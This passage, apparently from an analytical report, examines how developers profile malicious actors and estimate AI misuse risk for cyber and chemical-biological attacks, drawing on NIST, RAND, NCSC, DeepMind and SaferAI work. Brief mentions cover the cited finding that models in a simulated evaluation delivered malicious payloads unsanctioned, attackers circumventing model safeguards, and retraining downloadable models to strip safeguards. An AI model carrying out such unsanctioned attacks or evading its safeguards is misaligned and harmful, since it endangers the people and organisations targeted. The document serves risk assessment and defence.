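The appendices name categories and dimensions but don't define levels for them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute cites two documents that grade attackers, but it doesn't use either scale to describe the actors in its appendices.

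The older scale is in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012), which helps federal agencies and other organizations assess risks from their use of information systems. Its tables grade an adversary's capability, intent and targeting (roughly, how closely it focuses on a particular organization). In NIST's risk model, an adversary with these characteristics may start an attack, and the target's vulnerabilities and security controls affect whether the attack does harm.

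Grading these characteristics separately would improve misuse profiles. A developer could rate the ransomware group's capability with and without the model while keeping the intent rating the same. Readers would then see exactly what the developer expected the model to change. Intent would also be rated in chemical and biological profiles, which currently have no dimension for it.

Targeting is much less useful here. An organization using SP 800-30 may be the victim of the attack, whereas an AI developer is usually assessing harm to others and can't know how closely a criminal group is watching each hospital in the country. The capability ratings would need rewriting too. In its glossary, NIST describes an "advanced persistent threat" as a highly skilled adversary with significant resources that typically tries to establish a lasting presence in an organization's computer systems. That description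 fits an intelligence service but not a person trying to make a chemical weapon. NIST acknowledges part of this problem in the cyber appendix, warning that existing frameworks mainly concern cyber risks to an organization and suggesting that developers adapt them.

The other scale comes from RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights from theft and has five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes a range from opportunistic criminals who want money to nation-state operations with large resources. OC3 includes well-known criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organizations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, and the top countries can run more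 than 100 of these a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as priorities, each roughly comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

Figures like these would make the institute's categories much clearer. Two evaluators who read "extensive resources" could imagine budgets that differ a hundredfold. The levels also describe operations, not just actors. The same intelligence service might run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another, so a developer using the scale has to consider how much effort an actor would put into the harm being assessed. Irregular explains that the researchers estimated how feasible each of 38 attack methods would be for different categories of attacker. A developer could make the same kind of estimate for each task in a misuse chain.

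For most misuse, though, the scale measures the wrong ability, because it is about breaking into a developer's systems. The placements below are illustrative:

| Actor | Category in the second draft | Level on RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware group that rents its software | Financially motivated, low sophistication | OC3 or lower, depending on its skills and money |
| Intelligence service | State, high sophistication | OC4, or OC5 for a top-priority operation |
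| Well-funded terrorist organization | Organized violent group | OC3 |
| Biologist with a PhD | Individual with advanced scientific training | No clear level |

The biologist might be unable to hack, and so would rank near the bottom of the scale, but could still be very dangerous with a model's help. OC3 also includes both terrorist organizations and disgruntled employees. RAND explains that defending against them takes a comparable investment, which is a good reason to group them in a security budget. But a model might not help them to a similar degree. Attackers at higher levels are always harder to stop, though they can pose a lower marginal risk.

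Levels can also make a judgement look more certain than it is. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about the defences needed at the lower levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the measures for OC3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. NIST similarly warns in SP 800-30 that risk assessments are often not precise instruments of measurement.

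The RAND scale works best where the actor has to steal the model. The institute cites the report in Practice 3.1, where the developer considers who might try to steal it. The same levels would suit the part of the chemical and biological appendix on an actor's ability to take model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the five levels to secret research ideas, which also have to be kept from attackers. For an actor's other characteristics, a developer would need new levels based on, for example, years of laboratory experience or months available for the work.

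### What government is supposed to supply

For chemical and biological misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute expects government agencies to provide threat profiles and information about misuse scenarios, including how likely anyone is to attempt them. Developers would assess what the model can do and how it affects existing barriers. The institute says the assessment requires close coordination between agencies and developers.

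This is a sensible way to divide the work, because an AI company has few ways to find out who is trying to buy a dangerous pathogen and an agency may not know what an unreleased model can do. But the institute doesn't say which agency would supply the profiles or how a developer would request one, and it leaves how public and private expertise would work together to future work. Small companies and developers outside the United States could find it especially hard to get this help.

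Profiles from government would also be harder for outsiders to check. If the details are classified, the developer can't publish them, and readers can't tell whether the developer's tests matched the actor. The institute suggests that developers could publish the broad categories of actor and the dimensions they considered, while sharing detailed profiles with a more limited group. The public might then learn that a company had considered a lone actor with limited expertise, but not how much expertise it assumed the actor had.

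For cyber misuse, the institute mostly refers developers to public sources, including advisories from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the names and groupings that Microsoft and CrowdStrike use for attackers. A developer could write a reasonable ransomware profile from these without speaking to an official.

A developer can still do much of the work of profiling chemical and biological threat actors without government help. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends drawing on past incidents and on groups of experts who understand both the science and security. It mentions the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Public lists of emergency planning scenarios from the Department of Homeland Security can provide examples of attacks. A developer that can't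 manage this can instead compare its model with a better-studied one, which the institute considers especially valuable for organizations with limited resources.

None of these sources will reliably show how many people want to carry out an attack. Experts can judge whether a biology graduate with six months and a small budget could complete a task, but they may have little idea how many such graduates would try. The developer can still write a conditional profile, which specifies a person's goal, skills, time, money and access to models, and use it to assess what that person could do if they tried. RAND's work on research secrets similarly describes the protection a secret would probably need against attackers of a given capacity. A conditional profile lets an evaluator choose suitable volunteers and set a realistic time limit. The developer can add the likelihood that such a person exists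 and would attempt the attack once an agency is able to supply it.

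## Mapping model capabilities onto the steps of an attack

Once a developer has described an actor's goal, skills, time and money, it can work out where a model would help that actor. The second draft does not give a single procedure for this, but its advice in Practice 1.2 and the two appendices can be combined into three steps. The developer lists the tasks the actor must complete to cause the harm, identifies what currently blocks the actor at each one, and asks whether the model would remove that obstacle.

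Practice 1.2 goes straight from the chain of tasks to the relevance of the model's capabilities, so a developer could easily forget the blocks. A developer that does is likely to judge a capability by how impressive it looks. But a model that writes excellent code does little to help a group cause harm if the group already has good programmers, and a perfect explanation of a laboratory procedure does little for somebody who has no laboratory.

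### Barriers to chemical and biological misuse

In the chemical and biological appendix, the U.S. AI Safety Institute sorts the blocks into three kinds of barrier:

- *Technical barriers* are the scientific difficulties of making or obtaining an agent and delivering it. They include missing tacit knowledge, gaps in expertise between disciplines, and trouble working out why an experiment failed.
- *Operational barriers* are logistical. The actor may lack facilities, equipment, money, time or people, and suppliers may screen customers and orders.
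- *Motivational barriers* are the doubts, reluctance and fears that the previous section described.

A model can lower technical barriers directly, by giving detailed guidance and helping to solve problems. It can't supply a building or a machine, so its help with operational barriers is mostly indirect. For example, it might work out the minimum an actor needs, or suggest another method when the preferred one is unavailable. The institute expects models to help more readily with developing laboratory protocols than with acquiring specialized equipment.

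The same barrier can be high for one actor and low for another. A trained biologist may face few technical barriers but have nowhere private to work, while a well-funded violent group may have premises but no scientist. A model that answers laboratory questions well would help the group much more. The institute also notes that some actors are already likely to succeed by certain routes, such as making a known pathogen in a professional laboratory, where a model adds less risk.

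Barriers also work in combination. An actor who has overcome every technical barrier but can't get the equipment still can't carry out the attack, which the institute notes may limit the harm. But even a little help with the equipment could be decisive for that actor, and a developer that rates each barrier separately would probably call such help minor.

### Table D.4 and the pathway alternative

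Table D.4 in the appendix groups the chemical and biological tasks that evaluators might measure into seven categories. Each category has a "use profile" based on how its legitimate uses compare with its harmful ones. "Mixed dual-use" capabilities have many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse. "High-impact dual-use" capabilities have significant legitimate uses but could do serious harm, and "predominantly harmful" ones have very few legitimate uses. The last column below was added for illustration and is not part of Table D.4.

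| Task category | Use profile | Possible help to a malicious actor | Barrier mainly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge integration | Mixed dual-use | Planning dangerous experiments more efficiently | Technical |
| Laboratory assistance | High-impact dual-use | Doing complex experiments with less expertise | Technical |
| Laboratory automation | High-impact dual-use | Automating or outsourcing key processes | Operational |
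| Agent acquisition or synthesis | High-impact dual-use | Obtaining a dangerous agent with less expertise | Technical |
| Design and computer testing of agents | High-impact dual-use | Making a pathogen more harmful | Technical |
| Weaponization and dissemination | Predominantly harmful | Turning an agent into a usable weapon | Technical |
| Biosecurity circumvention | Predominantly harmful | Getting round safety and security controls | Operational and motivational |

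The use profiles help developers decide who should have access to a capability. The institute suggests basic identity checks and monitoring may be enough for mixed dual-use capabilities. For high-impact ones, a developer might also confirm that the user belongs to a suitable institution. It might restrict predominantly harmful capabilities very tightly.

The profiles are much less helpful for judging how far a capability would advance a particular actor. For example, reviewing scientific literature has the mildest profile, but it could be what a small group without a scientist needs to get started. Advice on dissemination has the most severe profile, but it is little use to someone who can't produce an agent.

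The institute partly acknowledges this problem. It says the table presents capabilities as relatively standalone tasks, and it calls mapping them along the pathways in threat profiles "an alternative and potentially more useful approach". A developer could arrange the tasks by stage of misuse, or by the steps of a particular laboratory process. This would help show where mitigations would work best. For instance, if several routes to an agent all depend on an order from a commercial supplier, better screening by suppliers might block more of them than a filter on the model.

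The appendix doesn't include such a map, probably because publishing one would be dangerous. The institute lists specific steps in the chemical and biological attack chain among the details that may be better shared with a limited group. The public version is therefore less useful, and developers must either make the better one themselves or get it from the government.

### Finding the bottleneck in a cyberattack

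Developers can map cyberattacks much more openly, because they can use the public catalogues and advisories mentioned in the previous section. Catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK list the methods attackers use to reach each intermediate goal. The institute also recommends models that show the usual order of an attack's stages. The best known is the Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin. It has seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's aim.

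NIST suggests looking along the chain for *bottlenecks*, the steps that now hold back a type of actor or attack. The developer should compare the model with the software attackers already have. If a ransomware group can already scan thousands of networks with a free tool, a model that scans equally well does not remove a bottleneck.

Removing one can increase harm in three ways:

- *Automation* lets existing attackers carry out more attacks with the same resources. A model might gather public information about targets or adapt malware to each victim, both of which take time.
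- *Attainment* makes existing attackers more likely to succeed, for example by giving them techniques that were too expensive or difficult. Emails tailored to one recipient may work better than generic ones, but take longer to write.
- *Accessibility* lets many more people attempt an attack. The institute's example is a model that can reliably coach a non-expert through every phase.

A model can provide automation by taking over one time-consuming task. To make a whole attack accessible to a novice, it has to help with every task the novice can't do, since one remaining obstacle may be enough to stop the attack. A high score on one skill is therefore better evidence of automation or attainment than of accessibility, unless the novice lacked only that skill.

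The developer also has to decide how good the model must be before it removes an obstacle for the attacker. Finding a common flaw in a website is far easier than finding one in a well-protected operating system, although both count as vulnerability discovery. The number of attempts the attacker gets also matters. An attacker debugging an exploit on a private computer can let the model fail many times, but one using the exploit against a closely monitored target may get only one chance.

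### One chain, two actors

Suppose the ransomware group and the intelligence service from the earlier examples both want to steal a manufacturer's confidential files. The group wants to be paid not to publish them, and the service wants the technical secrets they contain. The entries are illustrative.

| Task | Ransomware group | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what systems the company uses | Takes time for each victim. A model would let the group attack more companies. | Analysts already do this. A model would save some of their time. |
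| Break in through a software flaw | Nobody can write the exploit. A capable model would remove the block. | Specialists can write it. A model would save time at most. |
| Reach the files without being noticed | Detection often ends the attack, but the group can try another company. An unreliable model could still help. | Detection could ruin months of work. Only a very reliable model would help. |
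| Make use of the files | The threat to publish them is enough. A model would add little. | There are too many foreign-language documents to read. A model could remove the block. |

As in the earlier examples, help with exploit-writing matters far more to the group than to the service. Help with sorting and translating documents matters far more to the service. The mapping starts from the attacker's tasks, so it includes document translation. A developer that started from a list of dangerous capabilities would probably leave translation out, since office workers use it every day.

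Rating the same step differently for different attackers has some official support. In NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), the British government's cyber security agency graded how much AI would help three tiers of attacker over two years. It gave its highest rating, "significant uplift", only to less-skilled attackers, whom it expected to get much better, from a low base, at tricking people and obtaining passwords. For moving through a network, it expected minimal uplift for states and organized criminals and none for less-skilled attackers.

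The NCSC gave all three tiers the same rating for copying data out of a network, though, and it put organized crime groups in the same tier as capable states. The ransomware group and a mid-ranking intelligence service could therefore have the same ratings in every row. The ratings would not show the difference in the last row of the table, which depends on what each actor wants to do with the files, because the tiers mostly reflect skill and resources.

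### Google DeepMind's map of attack costs

The most detailed published attempt to find these bottlenecks is Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025). The paper is based on the idea that AI's main danger in this field is making resource-intensive stages of an attack much easier, and it aims to identify those stages and test models on them.

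The researchers first studied more than 12,000 instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past breaches. They chose seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
- interception of communications
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
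- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

The seven chains overlap. Phishing is a way into a network, while ransomware is something an attacker uses after getting in, and one attack can involve both. The researchers give a ransomware attack on the lender LoanDepot as an example of phishing, and WannaCry, which was also ransomware, as an example of malware.

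To find the bottlenecks, the researchers analysed breach records from Google's security company Mandiant and then surveyed ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 major attacks since 2010. The experts estimated the working days and money needed to repeat each stage of an attack, assuming the attacker was a Google security expert of median skill with no AI tools. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

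| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (researching the target) | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious code) | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Delivery (getting it to the target) | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation (using a flaw to break in) | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Installation (gaining a lasting foothold) | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |
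| Command and control (directing the hacked machines) | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives (stealing or destroying something) | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |

One case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, distorts the last row. Without it, the average cost of that stage falls to $16,500 and its share to 11%.

The shares put a rough limit on how much a model could reduce the cost of an attack. If a model eliminated the cost of weaponization, an attack with the average shares would still cost 64% as much as before. Reconnaissance would then be the largest item, at 30% of the remaining cost. A developer should therefore search for bottlenecks again, assuming that the model has removed the first one.

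But these are the bottlenecks of one imaginary attacker, a median Google expert. Using the same expert for every attack made the estimates comparable, and the researchers also estimated the minimum a sophisticated adversary would need. Neither estimate shows where a group without any such expert would get stuck. That group may be unable to prepare the malicious code, whatever it could afford to spend. The 13 attacks were also chosen for their exceptional impact, so a developer can learn little from them about routine fraud.

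Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges from the security company Pattern Labs, allowing it 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11: both trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on staying hidden, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. With so few challenges in each group, one more success could have changed a rate noticeably.

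The researchers concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly helped them work faster and at larger scale. In the institute's terms, AI offered automation more than attainment. The researchers also found that existing tests neglected skills such as evading detection, where the model had done best.

According to the researchers, those skills matter mainly during installation and command and control, the two stages that took the smallest average shares of resources in the survey. The chance of failure at each stage also matters, because an attacker who is caught loses everything spent on the earlier stages. The model's best skill can therefore matter more than those small shares suggest. The framework also calls for a score of how much a model lowers an attack's cost, but the test results don't provide one, because a solved challenge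 doesn't show how much time or money the model saved.

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a successor in 2026, but other researchers have taken up parts of the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, adapted its diagram of the attack chain and found extensive evidence that AI can help attackers at several steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) comes closer to what a threat profile needs. It chooses scenarios by matching attackers with plausible targets, since actors at the lowest level of RAND's scale typically won't attack a well-guarded defence target. It also considers which model capabilities would help the attacker most.

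### When the steps don't fit the map

The simplest way to estimate an attack's overall chance of success is to multiply the chances of success at each step. If an attack has five steps and attackers succeed at each 60% of the time, the overall chance is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. This is correct only if each figure is the chance of success for attackers who have already completed the earlier steps.

Testing each step separately may not provide that figure. Suppose half the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 30% of the time. The average success rate at each step is still 60%, but about 30% of attacks now succeed, nearly four times the share obtained by multiplying the averages. This is because the attackers who get through the first step are mostly the skilled ones, who are more likely to get through the others.

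*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplied the success rates for each phase of one attack and got 0.084, while evidence from a full-chain test gave 0.60 for a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The paper leaves this sevenfold gap as an open question. The phase rates came from 2025 work by Barrett and colleagues, so they may have been too low for a newer model. Treating the phases as independent may not be the cause, because each rate was meant to be conditional on earlier success. A developer with only the phase-by-phase figures would have badly underestimated what the model did in the full test.

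How well an attacker completes one step can also affect the others. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats each of an attacker's tactics as either a success or a failure. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it counts breaking into a receptionist's account the same as breaking into an administrator's, even though the administrator's account makes most of the later steps much easier.

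Assessing each step separately is even less informative for AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions with little human help. The institute asks developers to consider both a model's skill at single tasks and groups of capabilities that could let it run a multi-step workflow or an entire attack. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) similarly distinguishes "uplift" from "autonomy", in which the AI runs the attack from beginning to end.

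A list of the steps in an attack usually leaves out the work of connecting them, which includes deciding what to try next, remembering what has been found and recovering from mistakes. This may be the hardest part for a novice, and an AI agent could take it over without being outstanding at any single step. The actor's hacking skill would then matter less, while money for computing and the ability to get past a model's safeguards would matter more.

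Evaluators can check for this by testing the whole chain. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. A single agent must link the steps to steal data from a protected database. Evaluators can let it process up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. Google DeepMind's limit of 30 commands per challenge would have ruled out an attack this long.

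Full-chain results have also exceeded some official expectations. In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved. A success rate of 0.60 in a simulation makes that judgement a poor basis for a new profile, although it doesn't prove that a model could succeed against an alert defender.

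An agent may not follow the steps of an attack in the expected order. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), some models delivered a malicious payload in simulation more often than they influenced a human reviewer, which was an earlier stage in the evaluation.

NIST expects human attackers to adapt their methods as defences improve, and they might also switch if an easier technique became available. If a model made exploits easy to write, a group that now relies on phishing might use those instead. A profile based on the group's old methods would still list persuasive writing as the bottleneck, so the developer would test the model's persuasive writing rather than its ability to write exploits.

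A new kind of target can make whole stages of an attack unnecessary. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined malicious "skills", add-ons that give AI agents instructions or code for particular jobs, and found that only 7.6% carried out reconnaissance. A skill runs with permissions the user has already granted, so the attacker has less need to study the system or hide from its defences. A profile based on the standard stages would therefore include barriers that this attacker never faces.

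Novices may also get past a block by paying someone else to deal with it. The NCSC thought skilled criminals would get round models' safeguards and sell AI-enabled tools as a service. A novice who buys one might never use the model directly, so a profile that covers only the novice's own conversations with it would miss most of the help. In chemical and biological misuse, the model itself might help the actor get past the block by suggesting other materials or methods when the actor can't get the usual ones.

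A developer can't list every route an actor might take. But for each obstacle the model might remove, the developer can ask what the actor would do next, and for each one that remains, whether the actor could avoid it or pay to get past it. If the answer changes the order of the tasks or brings in another person, the developer should write a second chain of tasks.

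## Estimating the risk of each profile

Once a developer has finished the profiles, it has to decide which ones deserve the most testing and protection. In both drafts, the developer estimates the risk of each profile separately and can then rank the estimates. Neither draft has a formula for this ranking.

### From impact to likelihood

Developers make these estimates under Practice 1.2 of the first draft or Practice 1.3 of the second.

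| | First draft, Practice 1.2 | Second draft, Practice 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | Impact if the misuse succeeds | Likelihood of harm, and impact if it occurs |
| Attempts | Their scale, frequency or probability | The number of malicious actors and their motivation, willingness and capacity |
| Comparison | Other resources available to the actor | Other tools available to the actor, as the baseline for marginal risk |
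| Defences | Anything outside the model that would stop the harm | Existing barriers, mitigations and society's preparedness |

The expected harm from an attack depends on how often people attempt it, how often they succeed, and how much harm each success causes. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asks about attempts, harm, and how much more effective the model would make the actor, but not about the chance of success. A group that attacks constantly and nearly always fails could therefore look as dangerous as one that usually succeeds. Estimating the likelihood of harm accounts for this difference.

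The second draft also separates the reasons an attack might happen, so a developer can show which of them the model would change. But the institute no longer asks directly how often actors would try an attack, so a developer could describe actors' motives at length without estimating the number of attempts.

The explicit marginal-risk baseline makes a profile's rank depend on when the developer assesses it. The tools already available to the actor include other AI models, so the same model adds less risk if a competitor has just released a similar one. This is reasonable for a single decision, but small increases accumulate. If five successive models each raised the harm from some attack by 10%, the harm would rise by 61% in total. A developer could guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed reference point, such as the tools available in a particular year.

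### Three factors for chemical and biological misuse

The chemical and biological appendix comes closest to a ranking procedure. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that the developer choose representative scenarios with different scales of harm and evaluate them on three factors:

- *Severity* is the harm a successful attack would do. It matters most for agents that spread from person to person and for those without a reliable medical treatment.
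- *Counterfactual effect* is the model's marginal risk for the actor in question.
- *Likelihood of overcoming barriers* is the chance that models will become able to remove particular obstacles within the period the developer is considering.

The developer then examines the high-priority scenarios in more detail. It considers whether the model would increase the number of actors attempting an attack, their chances of success or the harm an attack would cause. It also considers how defences such as disease surveillance would affect the risk.

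The third factor concerns what models will be able to do, though it is easy to misread as the likelihood of an attack. The institute expects government agencies to help developers judge that likelihood. Without such help, a developer can rank scenarios by how much a model could contribute to them, but may give a high rank to an attack that nobody wants to carry out.

The appendix gives no rule for combining the factors. Multiplying their scores is better than adding them, because a zero for counterfactual effect then makes the added risk zero. If the scores were added, a catastrophic scenario could rank highly even if the model contributed nothing to it.

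Suppose a state weapons programme and a small group with little training are both trying to make the same agent. These figures are invented:

| | State programme | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without the model | 90% | 1% |
| Chance of success with the model | 92% | 10% |
| Increase | 2 percentage points | 9 percentage points |

If both made the same number of attempts and a success by either did the same harm, the state would pose about nine times as much risk as the group. But the model would add four and a half times as much risk through the group as through the state, because the state was already likely to succeed without it. A developer that ranked profiles by total risk would test mainly for help to the state, even though its model adds less risk there.

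The stronger actor can still rank higher, however. If the state's attack would do ten times as much harm as the group's, its two percentage points would outweigh the group's nine.

It is also unclear which actors gain most from AI in cyber misuse. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) cites an NCSC assessment that only highly capable actors are likely to use the full potential of frontier AI in advanced operations in the near term. The paper itself predicts that small criminals will benefit through ready-made AI services. Both could be true, since states might gain more in their most difficult operations and criminals in the number of ordinary attacks they can carry out.

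### NIST's calculation for cyber misuse

Multiplying impact by likelihood works poorly for common cyberattacks, because no developer can estimate the likelihood of each one. In the cyber appendix, the U.S. AI Safety Institute instead suggests starting from the harm a type of attack does now and estimating how far the model would increase it. This current harm, or baseline, should include both the money stolen and indirect losses, such as lost sales and the cost of defences.

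The institute's example is a model that automates a task taking 20% of an attacker's operating time. If an attack used to take 100 hours, it now takes 80. In the time the attacker used to spend on 100 attacks, it can carry out 125:

1 / (1 − 0.20) = 1.25

If everything else stays the same, harm rises to 1.25 times the baseline, and the model's misuse risk is the added 0.25. If the model automated half of the operating time, the number of attacks would double, and if it automated 80%, the number would be five times as high.

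This example covers only automation. NIST says that attainment could raise the average success rate and that accessibility could raise the number of actors, but it does not combine the three effects. The calculation below extends NIST's example using invented values of 1.10 and 1.20.

| Factor | Multiplier | Where the profile supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per actor | 1.25 | The chain of tasks, with the time each task takes, and the model's relevance to each |
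| Success rate | 1.10 | The model's relevance to the tasks at which attacks now fail |
| Number of actors | 1.20 | The actor field, if it covers the skills and motives of people who don't yet attack |

1.25 × 1.10 × 1.20 = 1.65

The model would add 0.65 times the baseline harm. Adding the three increases separately would give 0.55, because that sum leaves out the extra attacks that the new actors carry out and the higher success rate of all the extra attacks. The baseline comes from the profile's remaining field, harm. The calculation assumes that a successful attack does as much harm as before.

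A developer can't rank profiles by these multipliers alone. If the multiplier is 1.65 for the ransomware profile and 1.05 for the intelligence service's, the model adds 65% to the first profile's baseline harm and 5% to the second's. The intelligence service then ranks first only if its baseline harm is more than 13 times that of the ransomware profile.

Baselines can be very uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime losses, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses in 2024, which the paper treats as a lower bound. A 25% increase would add $125 billion to the first figure and about $4 billion to the second. A profile's rank could therefore depend on the choice of data, especially if one profile is based on reported losses and another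 on estimates of all losses.

The risk also depends on how the developer releases the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies the harm by a number for exposure, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers. The number is below 1 for restricted access and can be above 1 for a downloadable model, because users can retrain it and remove its safeguards. Applying the same number to every profile would not change their order, but the paper's fuller equation allows a different number for each route of attack, which could change it.

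### When the effects are not proportional

The institute warns that even automation is unlikely to have such a simple effect. Attackers may already have chosen the easiest victims, so each additional target could be harder to break into, and harm would rise by less than 25%. Harm could also rise by more if cheaper attacks attracted new attackers. Developers can adjust their estimates for these effects or use a more complicated model.

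Developers who use the extended calculation also have to avoid counting the same effect twice. The 1.20 already includes the attackers drawn in by cheaper attacks, so a developer shouldn't increase the 1.25 to account for them too.

The new attackers may also be less skilled. If they succeeded only half as often as the existing ones, the overall multiplier would fall from 1.65 to about 1.51. Saving time also won't produce more attacks if time was never the limit. A ransomware group that can handle only a few negotiations at once may work shorter days instead of attacking more targets.

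A larger problem is that attacks that do not happen yet have a baseline of zero, and any multiple of zero is zero. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. A model that made this possible would create a serious new risk, but the calculated risk would be zero.

The institute has a separate method for rare, severe events, in which the developer multiplies an event's impact by how much the model increases its likelihood. The developer can estimate both by combining the independent judgements of several experts or by studying major past attacks.

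A survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, is an example of this kind of estimate. The researchers asked experts to suppose that a particular AI capability for making worms was widely available. Under that assumption, the experts' median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the researchers describe all the estimates as highly uncertain.

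Ranking the profile requires knowing the starting likelihood as well as the fact that it tripled, because the added risk depends on both. For an attack costing $10 billion, going from 1% to 3% adds $200 million in expected harm, while going from 10% to 30% adds $2 billion. The survey result also rests on the assumption that the capability exists and is widespread, so a developer would still have to estimate whether its own model had the capability and whether it would be the first to make it available.

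### SaferAI's nine risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by the research organization SaferAI and co-authors, is one of the most detailed attempts to quantify the risk from profiles like these. It presents nine models of cyber risk, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. The attackers, graded on RAND's scale, range from amateurs who send phishing emails to states engaged in espionage. Each model estimates the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage in dollars. The first three are the factors in the extended calculation above. With the fourth, the models can also account for AI making each successful attack worse.

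The researchers first estimated these values for a world in which attackers got almost no help from AI. They then asked how the values would change if an AI system could solve particular tasks from two collections of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine security experts answered this question in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Each expert made 50 estimates per round and gave a range for each. This was too slow to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers instead used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different experts.

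A Monte Carlo simulation combined the answers by repeatedly drawing a value for each factor from the experts' ranges and multiplying the values together. The resulting range of possible annual losses for each scenario shows how uncertain the estimate is.

The best AI systems of October 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in amateur phishing. Otherwise, AI did not consistently help weaker or stronger attackers more. In the ransomware scenarios, the number of groups attacking small companies rose, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. A developer therefore can't assume that an attacker's skill determines the profile's rank.

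No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, but the number of attempts per actor, the only factor that changes in NIST's example, was never the most important. The simulated experts mentioned the risk of being caught and the lack of infrastructure as limits on further attacks. If they are right, a developer that stops at NIST's figure of 1.25 could miss most of the risk.

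Some results look like artifacts of the method. Estimated risk fell below the baseline for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead these attackers or slow them down, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline did, which lowered the averages. A developer shouldn't conclude from this that AI would make a state's spies less dangerous.

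In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

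SaferAI also uses a different baseline from the one in Practice 1.3. It compares attackers who use AI with attackers who get almost no help from it, while the institute wants a comparison with everything now available, including existing models. If existing models had already raised harm to 1.5 times the level without AI, and a new one would raise it to 1.65 times, the new model would increase harm by 10%, not 65%. SaferAI also assumes that attackers have full access to what the AI can do, and leaves out any improvement in defences. Both choices would tend to make the estimates too high for a well-protected model.

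Asking experts to estimate so many separate values may not be the most accurate approach. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong forum post about SaferAI's work, guessed that it would be better to describe the AI system to experts and ask them directly for the annual risk. This is plausible, because errors in separate estimates can multiply and experts may find questions about a single attack technique unnatural. But one overall figure would not show which step of the attack worried them, so an evaluator would not know what to test. A developer could ask for both kinds of estimate and investigate any large difference.

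### Can anyone estimate intent?

All these methods need an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, and a strong objection is that nobody can know this. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that attackers do not publish how many campaigns they run and that victims often keep quiet. Their human experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of actors than about the chance of success. A precise risk score could therefore include a number that is largely a guess.

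Expert judgement may be the only source of these estimates for now. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early risk models must rely on it, and points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. But a nuclear engineer estimates how often equipment fails, whereas threat actors can change their plans when a new tool becomes available.

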